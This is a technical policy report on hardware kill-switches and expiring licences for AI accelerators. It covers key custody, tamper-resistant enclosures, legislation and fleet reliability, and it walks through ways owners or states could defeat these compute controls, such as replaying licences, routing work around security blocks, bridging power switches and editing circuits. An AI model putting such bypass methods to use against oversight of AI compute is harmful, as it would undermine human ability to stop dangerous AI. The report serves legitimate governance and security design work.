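The controller doesn't have to run firmware. ReGate detects idle vector units with a state machine, a circuit that steps through a few fixed states and has no program for anyone to replace. An off-switch could use a similar fixed circuit to check orders or licences and hold the permit.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, tested the authentication part of this idea. Its module checks each command on the chip, using a stored secret key and a counter that rejects repeated messages, then disables or throttles the computation. The module has no software interface through which anyone could bypass it. In simulations of two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, it authenticated commands correctly and rejected replays.

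The cryptographic circuit takes up less than one part per million of a GPU's die area, which on an 800-square-millimetre die is a square at most 28 micrometres on a side. Authenticating a command takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 0.8 microseconds at 1.75 gigahertz. The cryptography therefore adds very little area or delay compared with the power switches. The thesis doesn't test those switches, because its module acts on the computation and doesn't change the supply voltage.

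If chips shared a stored secret key, anyone who extracted it from one chip could forge commands for all of them. Manufacturers could give each chip a different secret, but someone would then have to guard a list of millions. With public-key signatures, the chip contains nothing that would help a thief sign a command. The circuit that checks signatures can also be small. Ansari notes that the security blocks Petrie proposed in 2025 check public-key signatures with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which is less than half a millionth of the H100's 80 billion.

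A fault in a fixed circuit remains until the owner replaces the chip, whereas a manufacturer can correct faulty firmware with an update.

| Control path | What an attacker needs | Repair after sale | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the program (setpm) | Permission to run a program | None needed, because it works as intended | Simulated, with control logic tested on reprogrammable hardware |
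| Signed firmware without licences | A flaw in the firmware or the maker's key | Update the firmware and raise the ratchet | In use on the H100, though not as an off-switch |
| Signed firmware with licences | A flaw, the maker's or regulator's key, or a physical attack | Update the firmware and raise the ratchet | Design on paper |
| Fixed authentication circuit | The stored secret, a design flaw or a physical attack | Replace the chip | Simulated in two GPU designs |

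The best design seems to combine a small fixed circuit with firmware. The circuit would hold the permit and check signatures, and the firmware would handle everything that might need to change, such as saving data before a shutdown. Flawed firmware could then delay an orderly shutdown, but it couldn't issue a permit.

A fixed circuit answers the claim that the controller must run software. It doesn't settle whose orders the circuit should accept.

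### Who holds the keys

A government can have the legal power to order a shutdown without the technical means to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act covers models that cost $100 million or more to train, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026), but it would not give the Department of Homeland Security a key. With signed licences, a regulator could stop the chips without the company's help.

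Petrie thinks chip makers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. They could still distribute licences signed by a regulator, so the regulator wouldn't have to run the servers.

But in Petrie's design the regulator's authority ultimately depends on the manufacturer, so the switch is only as trustworthy as whoever signs its firmware. The chip identifies the regulator by a public key stored in the firmware, and only the manufacturer's signature protects that firmware. Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key could sign a version with a different regulator's key in it, or with no licence check at all. Someone who stole the signing key could do this, as could an employee who slipped a back door into an official release.

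A public key fixed in the silicon would free the regulator from that dependence. But theft of the matching private key would be much harder to remedy, because the manufacturer couldn't replace the public key with an update. The chip would need spare keys from the start and a fuse to retire each one.

Losing a key causes the opposite problem. If a regulator's only signing key is destroyed, nobody can renew licences, and every chip stops when its allowance runs out. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Suppose that during the chips' lifetime each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others:

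| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that nobody legitimate can |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| All of three keys | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The 5% is an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small percentage. Requiring every signature makes theft much harder but makes the system very vulnerable to a lost key, while requiring two out of three protects against both better than a single key does. The benefit shrinks if the regulators keep their keys in the same kind of device, because one flaw could then expose them all.

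The effect of a voting rule depends on whether the parties sign shutdown orders or licences to keep the chips running. Suppose four of five governments must agree. A shutdown then takes four governments if they sign shutdown orders, but only two if they sign licences, because any two can block a licence by refusing to sign. A licence scheme that requires broad agreement therefore makes the chips easy to stop. Some people would want that for dangerous AI, but a country whose hospitals or banks depended on the chips probably would not.

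### One country's switch in another country's chips

Export controls already give the United States influence over who can buy advanced chips. An off-switch under American control would extend that influence to chips that other countries had already bought and come to rely on. The US government could threaten to turn them off in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Even if it never did, buyers would have to plan for the possibility.

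China's reaction to much milder measures suggests how buyers might respond. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA executives in the summer of 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. A country with that worry can buy other chips or build its own. Ansari lists such sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through hardware, and adds that the approach depends on a concentration of chip manufacturing that may not last. According to the research Ansari cites, developing the mechanism would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years before enough chips had it.

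The usual proposal is to share control of the switch. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, for international governance. Chips would run certified firmware that checks their work against rules several countries had agreed on, so no government would write the rules alone.

That helps with trade disputes, but it leaves a hard choice about vetoes. If a country can veto a shutdown of the chips on its own territory, others can't use the switch to blackmail it, but they also can't use it to stop the country's government from misusing the chips. Without the veto, they could stop such a government, but the government might refuse to buy the chips for that reason. No arrangement of keys gets around this, because shutting down a state's chips against its will is technically the same act whether the aim is to prevent misuse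 or to coerce the state.

Licensing could be limited to cases where buyers have reason to accept it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) envisages licences for less trusted actors, or for future situations where the risks of AI development warrant them. Petrie suggested that chip makers might adopt licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Those customers would have to accept the switch to get the chip.

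### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, shortly after the Chinese summons, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its GPUs had any of these and argued that they never should. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identified the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

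The post's main argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, which hostile actors will look for and eventually find, whereas good security relies on several layers. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a backdoor for the government that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence made users trust the technology less.

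This objection is strongest against a remote command that turns chips off at once. Someone who stole the right key could stop a large part of the world's AI computing in seconds, and NVIDIA's GPUs are also used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar. Regulators could exempt such devices and cover only data-centre accelerators, but an attack on those accelerators would still be very damaging.

Offline licences carry less of this risk, because they involve no remote command. Someone who stole the licence key could keep unauthorised chips running but couldn't turn off anyone else's. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to prevent the regulator from issuing licences until the existing ones ran out, which would take days or weeks and give people time to respond.

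The key that signs firmware for NVIDIA's GPUs is already a powerful central control and a single point of failure. Someone who stole it could presumably sign a genuine-looking update that disabled the chips, although owners would still have to install it. An off-switch would add more keys and more ways to use them.

The post's other complaint is about consent. A phone's owner can choose whether to turn on remote wiping, but NVIDIA compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Openness partly answers this complaint, because an owner could know exactly how the licence worked before buying the chip. The Clipper Chip's flaws are a good argument for letting outsiders examine a design before anyone depends on it, and Petrie recommends independent auditors, adversarial testing and rewards for people who report flaws. But the owner still couldn't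 turn the mechanism off, and a mechanism that the owner could turn off would be useless against the owner. Better engineering won't settle this disagreement between NVIDIA and the supporters of licensing about who should have the final say over a chip.

NVIDIA's own emergency stop, Sentry, is consistent with the company's view that control belongs to the user, because the customer sets its rules.

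### From voluntary tracking to required checks

In 2026, Washington mostly debated how to find chips, not how to turn them off. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent chip smuggling to China. A July 2025 draft, House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have had the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

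The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to the committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. Rehman objects that inspections should be random, because owners who know the date can move the evidence. The quoted passages concern detection and don't require a diverted chip to stop working. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further methods, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

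The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location checks can protect privacy without government surveillance. In response to the sovereignty objection, it argues that if officials can verify where chips are, they can safely approve more exports, and foreign customers will have less reason to buy Chinese alternatives. This argument is plausible for location checks but harder to apply to an off-switch, which would let the exporting country disable chips rather than just locate them.

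The industry questioned whether the checks were practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

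On November 30, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* noted that the tool had been largely optional until then. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is few compared with the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The change matters for the argument about consent because NVIDIA now requires a security check of some customers, even if they don't want it.

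Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Chip Security Act may pass as part of the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among the measures bound for the Senate's version, and in mid-November Rehman expected the final text in December. If a location check then showed that a shipment of accelerators had gone missing, officials could investigate and block the buyer's next order, but the missing chips would keep working.

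## Expiring permission and resistance to tampering

An order to shut down can't reach a missing accelerator. Its new owner may run it without an internet connection, in a building nobody has found, behind walls that block radio signals. An owner at a known address could also discard the order before it reached the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip.

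A dead-man's switch turns a device off unless permission to run keeps arriving, whereas an ordinary off-switch leaves the device running until a shutdown command arrives. On a train, the dead-man's switch is a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold down.

| Situation | Switch that waits for an order to stop | Dead-man's switch |
|---|---|---|
| The authority wants the chip off and messages get through | Stops almost at once | Stops when its permission runs out |
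| The owner blocks the messages | Keeps running | Stops when its permission runs out |
| The chip is offline or shielded | Keeps running | Stops when its permission runs out |
| The licensing service or the network fails | Keeps running | Stops, although nobody wanted it to |

Website certificates offer a close parallel. A certificate proves a website's identity, and its issuer can revoke it if someone steals the site's key. But revocation has historically been unreliable, according to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* by ISRG, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt. ISRG therefore began issuing certificates that expire after six days and carry no address for checking whether they have been revoked.

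### When a licence doesn't arrive

A chip can't tell a refused licence from a broken cable, because in both cases nothing arrives. The time it can survive an outage is therefore tied to the time it keeps running after a refusal. Suppose a chip asks for a new licence when half its permission is left, and each licence restores the full amount:

| Permission lasts | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after a refusal |
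|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |

Requesting permission earlier narrows the gap between the last two columns. But no schedule guarantees that chips will keep running through a three-day outage and also stop within a day of a refusal.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices to deliver them in an emergency. Storing several licences on the chip, as in the firmware scheme, would also prevent interruptions. But if an AI system is spreading, even twelve hours is far too long. An authority would therefore want both a shutdown order that cooperative operators can carry out within seconds and licences that expire, which would eventually stop the chips of operators who don't cooperate.

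NVIDIA already sells software that needs a licence that can lapse: its virtual GPU software, which lets virtual machines share a data-centre GPU. According to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, an unlicensed virtual GPU starts at full capability, and NVIDIA restricts it in steps until it is limited to 3 frames a second and can't run CUDA, the software that most AI programs on NVIDIA chips depend on. This suits a vendor who doesn't want to interrupt a paying customer's work. An off-switch has to start restricted, because otherwise every restart would bring back full speed for a while.

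Licences also fail for mundane reasons. One that NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* lists is a virtual machine whose clock disagrees with the licence server's.

Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip whose licence lapses should fall back on a "baseline ruleset" instead of shutting down completely. The ruleset might allow any work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, or particular programs that the authorities have already signed as safe. A hospital could then keep running an approved diagnostic model during an outage. The ruleset would also limit the authority's power over chip owners, and Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights.

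The guarantee is of little use unless it is permanent, but then mistakes in it are permanent too, because nobody could reliably make owners install a correction. A model that looked safe when the authorities signed it might later turn out to be dangerous. The chip would also have to verify the size of its own cluster and how much data could flow out of it. A power gate can't make any of these distinctions and could only carry out the decision of a processor that did.

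### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The security blocks that Petrie proposed in September 2025 are the most detailed design for a dead-man's switch inside an accelerator. Each of the thousands of blocks works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, every block sets its usage allowance to zero. The logic that the block controls doesn't work yet.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonce to the authoriser, probably through the owner's network.
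3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block permits.
6. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

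Unplugging the server clears an ordinary power gate's off command, but in this design it clears the permission to run. The main design needs no permanent memory for used licences and no clock that could drift. The circuits that carry messages don't have to be trusted, because a forged licence fails the signature check however it arrives. They must work without a licence, though, or the chip could never request its first one.

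The allowance measures work rather than time, so a chip with enough permission for one day at full speed could run for ten days at a tenth of that speed. This is fine for stopping a large training run, which needs every chip at full load, but a lightly used chip would stop much later. As in the firmware scheme, the authoriser would have to stop owners from saving up permission, although here any saved permission would disappear whenever the chip lost power.

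The logic a block controls can be very simple, as long as the chip can't work without it. Petrie's simplest example is a circuit that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. Other blocks could control circuits that do addition.

**The odds of a repeated nonce.** An owner could reuse an old licence if a block ever generated a nonce that the authoriser had already approved. Petrie estimates the chance for a nonce of 128 bits by counting all the licences that a million chips would use in five years, at two per block per day. The paper gives the total as 36 × 10¹², but its stated 1,000 blocks per chip lead to a smaller number:

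1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is

3.65 × 10¹² / 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

The published total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, which gives the paper's figure of 10⁻²⁵. The slip makes no practical difference, because even if all million chips had 10,000 blocks and each block drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of even one match would be about one in six million.

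These odds depend on the numbers being truly random. If someone could bias the generator to keep producing the same few values, old licences would soon work again. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

**The area.** A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. On an NVIDIA H100 with 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take

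10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the transistors, and roughly the same share of the area. Ansari considers the budget tight, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such circuits against measurement and disturbance takes extra space. But there is room to be wrong. At 100,000 transistors per block the share would still be only 1.25%.

**The number of locks.** In computer security a defender usually has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Petrie's design aims to reverse this. If an attacker could defeat each block with 99.9% reliability, the chance of defeating all 10,000 on a chip would be

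0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or one chip in about 22,000. This assumes that one surviving block is enough to ruin the chip, which may be too optimistic. Chip makers already sell accelerators with some faulty cores turned off. At 99.9% reliability about ten blocks would survive on a typical chip, and if the owner could route work around ten dead spots, the attack would succeed more than half the time. The designers would have to place the blocks where the chip can't do without them.

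Having many blocks also doesn't protect against a weakness they all share, such as a flaw in the signature method. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip. Some blocks could replace the random number with a counter in permanent memory, which would need about 2,000 one-time bits for daily licences over five years. Others could use secret keys instead of public ones, or no cryptography at all. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence would have to reveal 50 that the block had picked at random. After five years, an outsider who had seen every licence might know half the secret. Guessing the rest of one licence would then take about 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year with an enforced delay of one second per attempt.

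At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks sends only 160 kilobytes each time it requests permission, but a cluster of 100,000 such chips sends 16 gigabytes. Petrie acknowledges that any channel for these messages may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet to protect their models.

### Adding a power switch to each block

Petrie's blocks gate the chip's logic rather than its power supply, so an unlicensed chip might still compute if someone found a path that no block controls. Each block could instead hold a local power switch closed and let it open when the allowance reaches zero. Nobody appears to have published such a hybrid, so what follows is this report's own analysis, using the illustrative 1,000-watt chip that draws 1,250 amperes at 0.8 volts.

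With one switch per block, the switches would match the 10,000 already estimated for that chip, each of 0.128 ohms and carrying 0.125 amperes on average. They must not feed a shared virtual rail. If an attacker kept 1,000 of them closed, their combined resistance would be 128 microohms, and a chip working at half its normal current would lose only

625 × 0.000128 = 0.08 volts

which is a tenth of the supply. It could probably still run at a reduced speed, so defeating one block in ten would be enough. Each switch therefore has to feed its own small island of circuits.

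If 10,000 blocks were spread over the array units and vector lanes of a chip like the TPUv5p modelled in ReGate, each block would control about 14 of them. Islands of that size look feasible, because ReGate gives each of the chip's 131,072 multiply-and-add units its own switch.

The main benefit is coverage. With logic gating, the designers have to find every path that could do useful work and put a block on it. With power gating, everything in the island stops, including paths they overlooked. The benefit is much smaller against other kinds of attack:

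| Kind of attack | Petrie's countermeasures | Would cutting the supply help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A new nonce every time | No |
| Routing work around the blocks | Audits of the layout, with several blocks on each path | Yes, because the whole island is dead |
| Disturbing a block during a check | Many separate blocks, random timing, detectors that reset the allowance | Only slightly, because the block itself stays powered |
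| Altering the circuit | Security logic right beside the logic it controls, duplicate counters | Partly |
| Extracting secrets | Public keys, so the chip holds no secret | No |
| Planting a flaw during design or manufacture | Audits, and taking apart a sample of finished chips | No |
| Breaking the cryptography | Several methods on each chip | No |

Power gating only partly protects against altered circuits, because an attacker could restore an island's power in two ways. One is to bridge the switch, which would take a connection thick enough to carry an eighth of an ampere and is harder than adding a signal wire. The other is to falsify the block's output, which would only require changing a signal, since the switch would then supply the current. Each block should therefore control both the logic and the supply, through separate outputs.

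Separate islands can't share their switches. On a common rail, a busy part of the chip can draw current through all the switches while another part is idle, but an island can draw current only through its own. If an island's peak current were three times its average, the total transistor width would have to triple, from the 39 metres estimated for a single large switch to 117 metres. The islands would also need clamps on the wires between them, because their allowances wouldn't run out at exactly the same moment. With 1,000 outputs per island and six transistors per clamp, the clamps would add 60 million transistors, less than 0.1% of the number in an H100. The delay that each clamp adds to a signal may matter more than the space it takes up.

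Turning off one island adds little noise to the power supply. Stopping 0.125 amperes in 10 nanoseconds, through wiring of 1 picohenry, produces a spike of about 12 microvolts. If all 10,000 islands turned off together under full load, the spike would be 10,000 times as large. Petrie's blocks have no central coordinator to prevent this, but the manufacturer could build a different delay into each one. At one island per nanosecond, the whole chip would turn off in 10 microseconds, and the current would fall by 125 amperes per microsecond. GPU supplies already handle rises of 2,000 amperes per microsecond. Each block would also need a small circuit to stop its island's clock and set the clamps before turning off the power.

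The same delays would prevent a surge when power returns. If the islands have a total capacitance of 10 microfarads, recharging them over 10 microseconds takes an average of 0.8 amperes, plus leakage. Waiting for licences would take far longer. The security blocks and the circuits that carry their messages need their own supply, which must stay on throughout.

The hybrid could therefore probably be built, but its better coverage would come with a constant 2% loss and require a good deal of design work. A chip that already had fine-grained power gates to save energy could add it fairly easily. On other chips, it would make more sense to have the 10,000 blocks gate only logic and to add a few dozen power switches, each controlling a larger region, as a second barrier. Each switch would close only if every block in its region signaled permission, though the wire carrying the combined signal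 would be an obvious target for tampering.

### Three attackers and three places for the lock

Little secure hardware is truly "tamper-proof", although people often describe it that way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses the term only for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat. Tamper-resistant protection is too expensive for some of those attackers to defeat. Tamper-evident protection may not stop anyone, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has interfered. A tamper-responsive device reacts to the interference, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

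By that definition, whether a lock is tamper-proof depends on who is attacking it. Ansari distinguishes three groups of attackers. Commercial owners want to avoid costs or reporting rules, and would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware, though selectively. States have laboratories that can take chips apart and alter them, and may be able to interfere with a chip's design or manufacture.

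Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to resist the middle group of attackers, such as a secret billion-dollar project. He aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. For 10,000 chips, a billion-dollar budget comes to $100,000 per chip. Resisting a state that attacks openly is the more ambitious goal.

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested any of these locks against all three attackers.

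| Where the lock is | Commercial owner | Well-funded group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulator on the board | Weak without seals and inspections | Almost none | Almost none |
| One controller on the die | Good, if the firmware is sound | Doubtful | Weak |
| Thousands of scattered blocks | Strong | Probably strong | Strong against work on one chip at a time, weak against a planted flaw |

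An owner can also get around a lock on the board by moving the chip to another board. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. One remedy is to pair the components so that a chip works only with its original board. The chip then has to check the board, which puts the lock back on the die.

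Scattering the blocks matters most when someone wants to unlock chips in bulk. Suppose every physical alteration takes one hour on a specialised machine. A single machine could unlock 10,000 chips in about 14 months if each chip had one controller, but would need more than 11,000 years if each had 10,000 blocks. Petrie adds that the features of the newest chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve.

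The microscopes and editing tools used to attack chips are getting cheaper, but chip features are also getting smaller and chips are gaining layers. These changes make it harder for an attacker to find a security circuit and for an inspector to find a planted flaw.

### An enclosure that can disable the chip

FlexHEG, the proposal for chips that check their own work against agreed rules, concentrates the protection in one place instead of scattering it. It puts the accelerator and its memory inside a secure enclosure, together with a "guarantee processor" that checks how the chip is used. The guarantee processor could require a licence, or block the chip if the owner hadn't installed a firmware update for, say, three months. Ansari points out that this design makes the protection easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee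 processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.

An enclosure can protect the lock only if it can detect attempts to open the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes walls containing a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if anything breaks through. Radio waves inside the enclosure could also reveal an intrusion, and other sensors could detect unusual light, radiation, temperature or voltage. If several sensors could each trigger the response on their own, an attacker could not prevent it by disabling just one.

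The response to tampering would erase the chip's secret keys. It could also disable the accelerator permanently, and Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to do this. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through important parts of the chip, and they have the advantage that manufacturers could add them to existing designs. A high voltage could also permanently connect thousands or millions of tiny links in the chip, called antifuses, which would stop the chip from working. The most experimental method is a layer of reactive material that would destroy the circuits with heat.

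Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen signing key could use the enclosures to destroy accelerators worldwide. A false alarm would still destroy a working chip, and in a cluster of thousands, the losses would add up even at a low false-alarm rate.

The enclosure's sensors need power, so if a breaker or a regulator turns everything off, they have to run on a battery, and an attacker could wait until it is empty. One alternative derives the chip's secret key from small manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations and destroys the key, with or without power. But reading the key takes seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks. And losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something that the key encrypts.

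Heat is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne were planning for chips of up to 1,200 watts, and NVIDIA's Rubin is expected to use 2,300. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger one can contain the cooling plate, but then either coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall or a heat exchanger has to carry the heat across it. Larger enclosures are also more likely to contain a part that fails, and for security nobody should open them for repairs. Designers could include spare accelerators to make up for failures.

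A larger enclosure, built around the whole board, can contain the voltage regulator and so keep the owner away from it. The guarantee processor could then turn off the regulator when the licence ran out, and anyone who tried to bypass it would first have to get through the enclosure. This would cut the supply without switches on the die or the 2% loss. This arrangement is an inference from the two designs, and it would protect the chip only as well as the enclosure did.

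Enclosures of this kind already protect specialised cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

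### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof. For companies and other non-state groups, tampering only has to cost more than complying. For states, the realistic standard is tamper evidence, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material. A state can alter a few chips in a laboratory, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to alter thousands one by one. Planting a flaw at the factory is the more serious danger because it affects every chip in a production run.

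Petrie and Aarne are less sure that physical attacks won't scale. A state that openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the problem and then work through its accelerators systematically. The outcome would depend on the success rate, the equipment, and the time per chip. On the one-hour assumption above, Ansari's argument holds for chips with thousands of scattered blocks. It looks weak for chips with a single controller, because 27 machines could unlock 10,000 of them in about two weeks.

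Tamper evidence is also easier to achieve. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI accelerators would take two to ten person-years. Tamper evidence works well against an owner who wants to cheat without getting caught. A company would have to limit knowledge of the tampering to a few trusted employees, and could tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost. These constraints wouldn't deter every company, since Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years with dozens of employees involved.

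Evidence of tampering is of limited use for an off-switch, though. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what a chip has done, but want a tamper-responsive one for guarantees about what it will do, which is the kind of guarantee an off-switch has to provide. A broken seal proves that someone has restarted a chip, but it doesn't stop the chip, and a government that has openly left a treaty won't be deterred by the seal.

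Evidence also requires an inspector who can see the chip. This is realistic in a declared data centre, but a sealed breaker or an unplugged rack is simpler to check there than any lock in the silicon. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if an authority could prove it had issued no licence for a particular chip, other countries would know that the chip was off without inspecting it. Proving that no licence was issued is technically harder than proving that one was, and the proof would not show that the chip was off if the owner had broken the lock.

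Nobody can inspect a smuggled chip, so its only protection is its own resistance to tampering. According to Ansari, neither Petrie's blocks nor a flexHEG enclosure for AI accelerators has yet gone through fabrication and physical attack tests. A treaty could reasonably accept seals and cameras for chips in declared buildings while requiring all of those chips to have expiring licences, in case some are later removed.

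## How reliably the switches would work across a fleet of chips

Some switches in a large fleet will break even if no owner tampers with them. In a failure on demand, a switch doesn't work when someone commands it to, so the chip keeps running. In a false trip, a switch cuts off a chip when nobody meant it to. Ordinary wear causes both errors one chip at a time. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables many supposedly independent switches at once.

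### How a power switch fails

Transistors can fail open or closed. If the wiring to a transistor wears through, it fails open and the circuits behind it lose power. If the thin insulation under its control electrode breaks down, it may fail closed and conduct permanently, even when its controller signals it to turn off. Failing closed is more dangerous in an off-switch, and it happens in industrial equipment. According to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, a motor can still move after its drive's safety function has cut it off if the drive's power transistors have short-circuited.

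On a die, thousands of transistors share the work, so one bad transistor matters little. Take the illustrative 1,000-watt chip, with 10,000 switches of 0.128 ohms each. Once its clocks have stopped it leaks 375 amperes at 0.8 volts, roughly like a resistor of 2.1 milliohms. If one switch sticks closed while the others open, the virtual rail settles at

0.8 × 0.0021 / (0.128 + 0.0021) = 0.013 volts

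which is far too low for the logic to work. With 100 switches stuck it would be about half a volt, enough for the registers to keep their data and perhaps for slow calculation. The likelier cause of a complete failure is therefore the control wire or circuit that all the switches share.

Designers can guard against a failed switch by adding another. With two in series, the chip keeps its power only if both stick closed, but either one can cut the power by mistake. Two in parallel make an accidental shutdown less likely but a failed shutdown more likely. The table assumes that each switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on demand and a one-in-a-hundred chance of tripping falsely in a given year, that faults are independent, and that nobody repairs them during the year.

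| Arrangement in each of 100,000 chips | Chips still running after an order | Chips cut off by mistake in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two in series | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Two in parallel | 200 | 10 |
| Three, with a majority vote | 0.3 | 30 |

The voting design, which looks best, would probably have three controllers vote on the signal to a single power switch, leaving that switch without a backup. A second switch in series on the die would drop another 2% of the supply voltage. The voltage regulator is already in series with the die, so it could serve as the second switch without adding to the voltage drop, provided its shutdown command took a separate path.

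### Small error rates in a large fleet

These error rates are illustrative, but they show that a switch reliable enough for the owner of one chip may not be reliable enough for the operator of 100,000. At a one-in-a-thousand failure rate, a shutdown order to the whole fleet would almost always leave between 70 and 130 chips running. For an even chance that every chip stops, the failure rate would have to be about seven in a million.

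If each chip had one false trip per century, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 1,000 a year, or 2.7 a day. Salpekar and colleagues already expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, about 80 a day, so false trips would add only 3% to the number of interruptions. If each false trip wasted the 4,900 GPU-hours that Meta's fault-tolerant system loses when one of its groups drops out, the fleet would lose about 0.6% of its computing time. A cluster that had to restart completely after every false trip could lose up to 5%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would consider a 1–2% rise in cost a significant burden in typical cases, and 5% if regulations required it.

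Scattered switches need much better components. In Petrie's design, with 10,000 security blocks on each chip, a single malfunctioning block could ruin a healthy chip. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly halting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Even if each block runs for an average of a million years before a false trip, each chip would have one about every century, and false trips would disable about 1,000 chips in the fleet every year.

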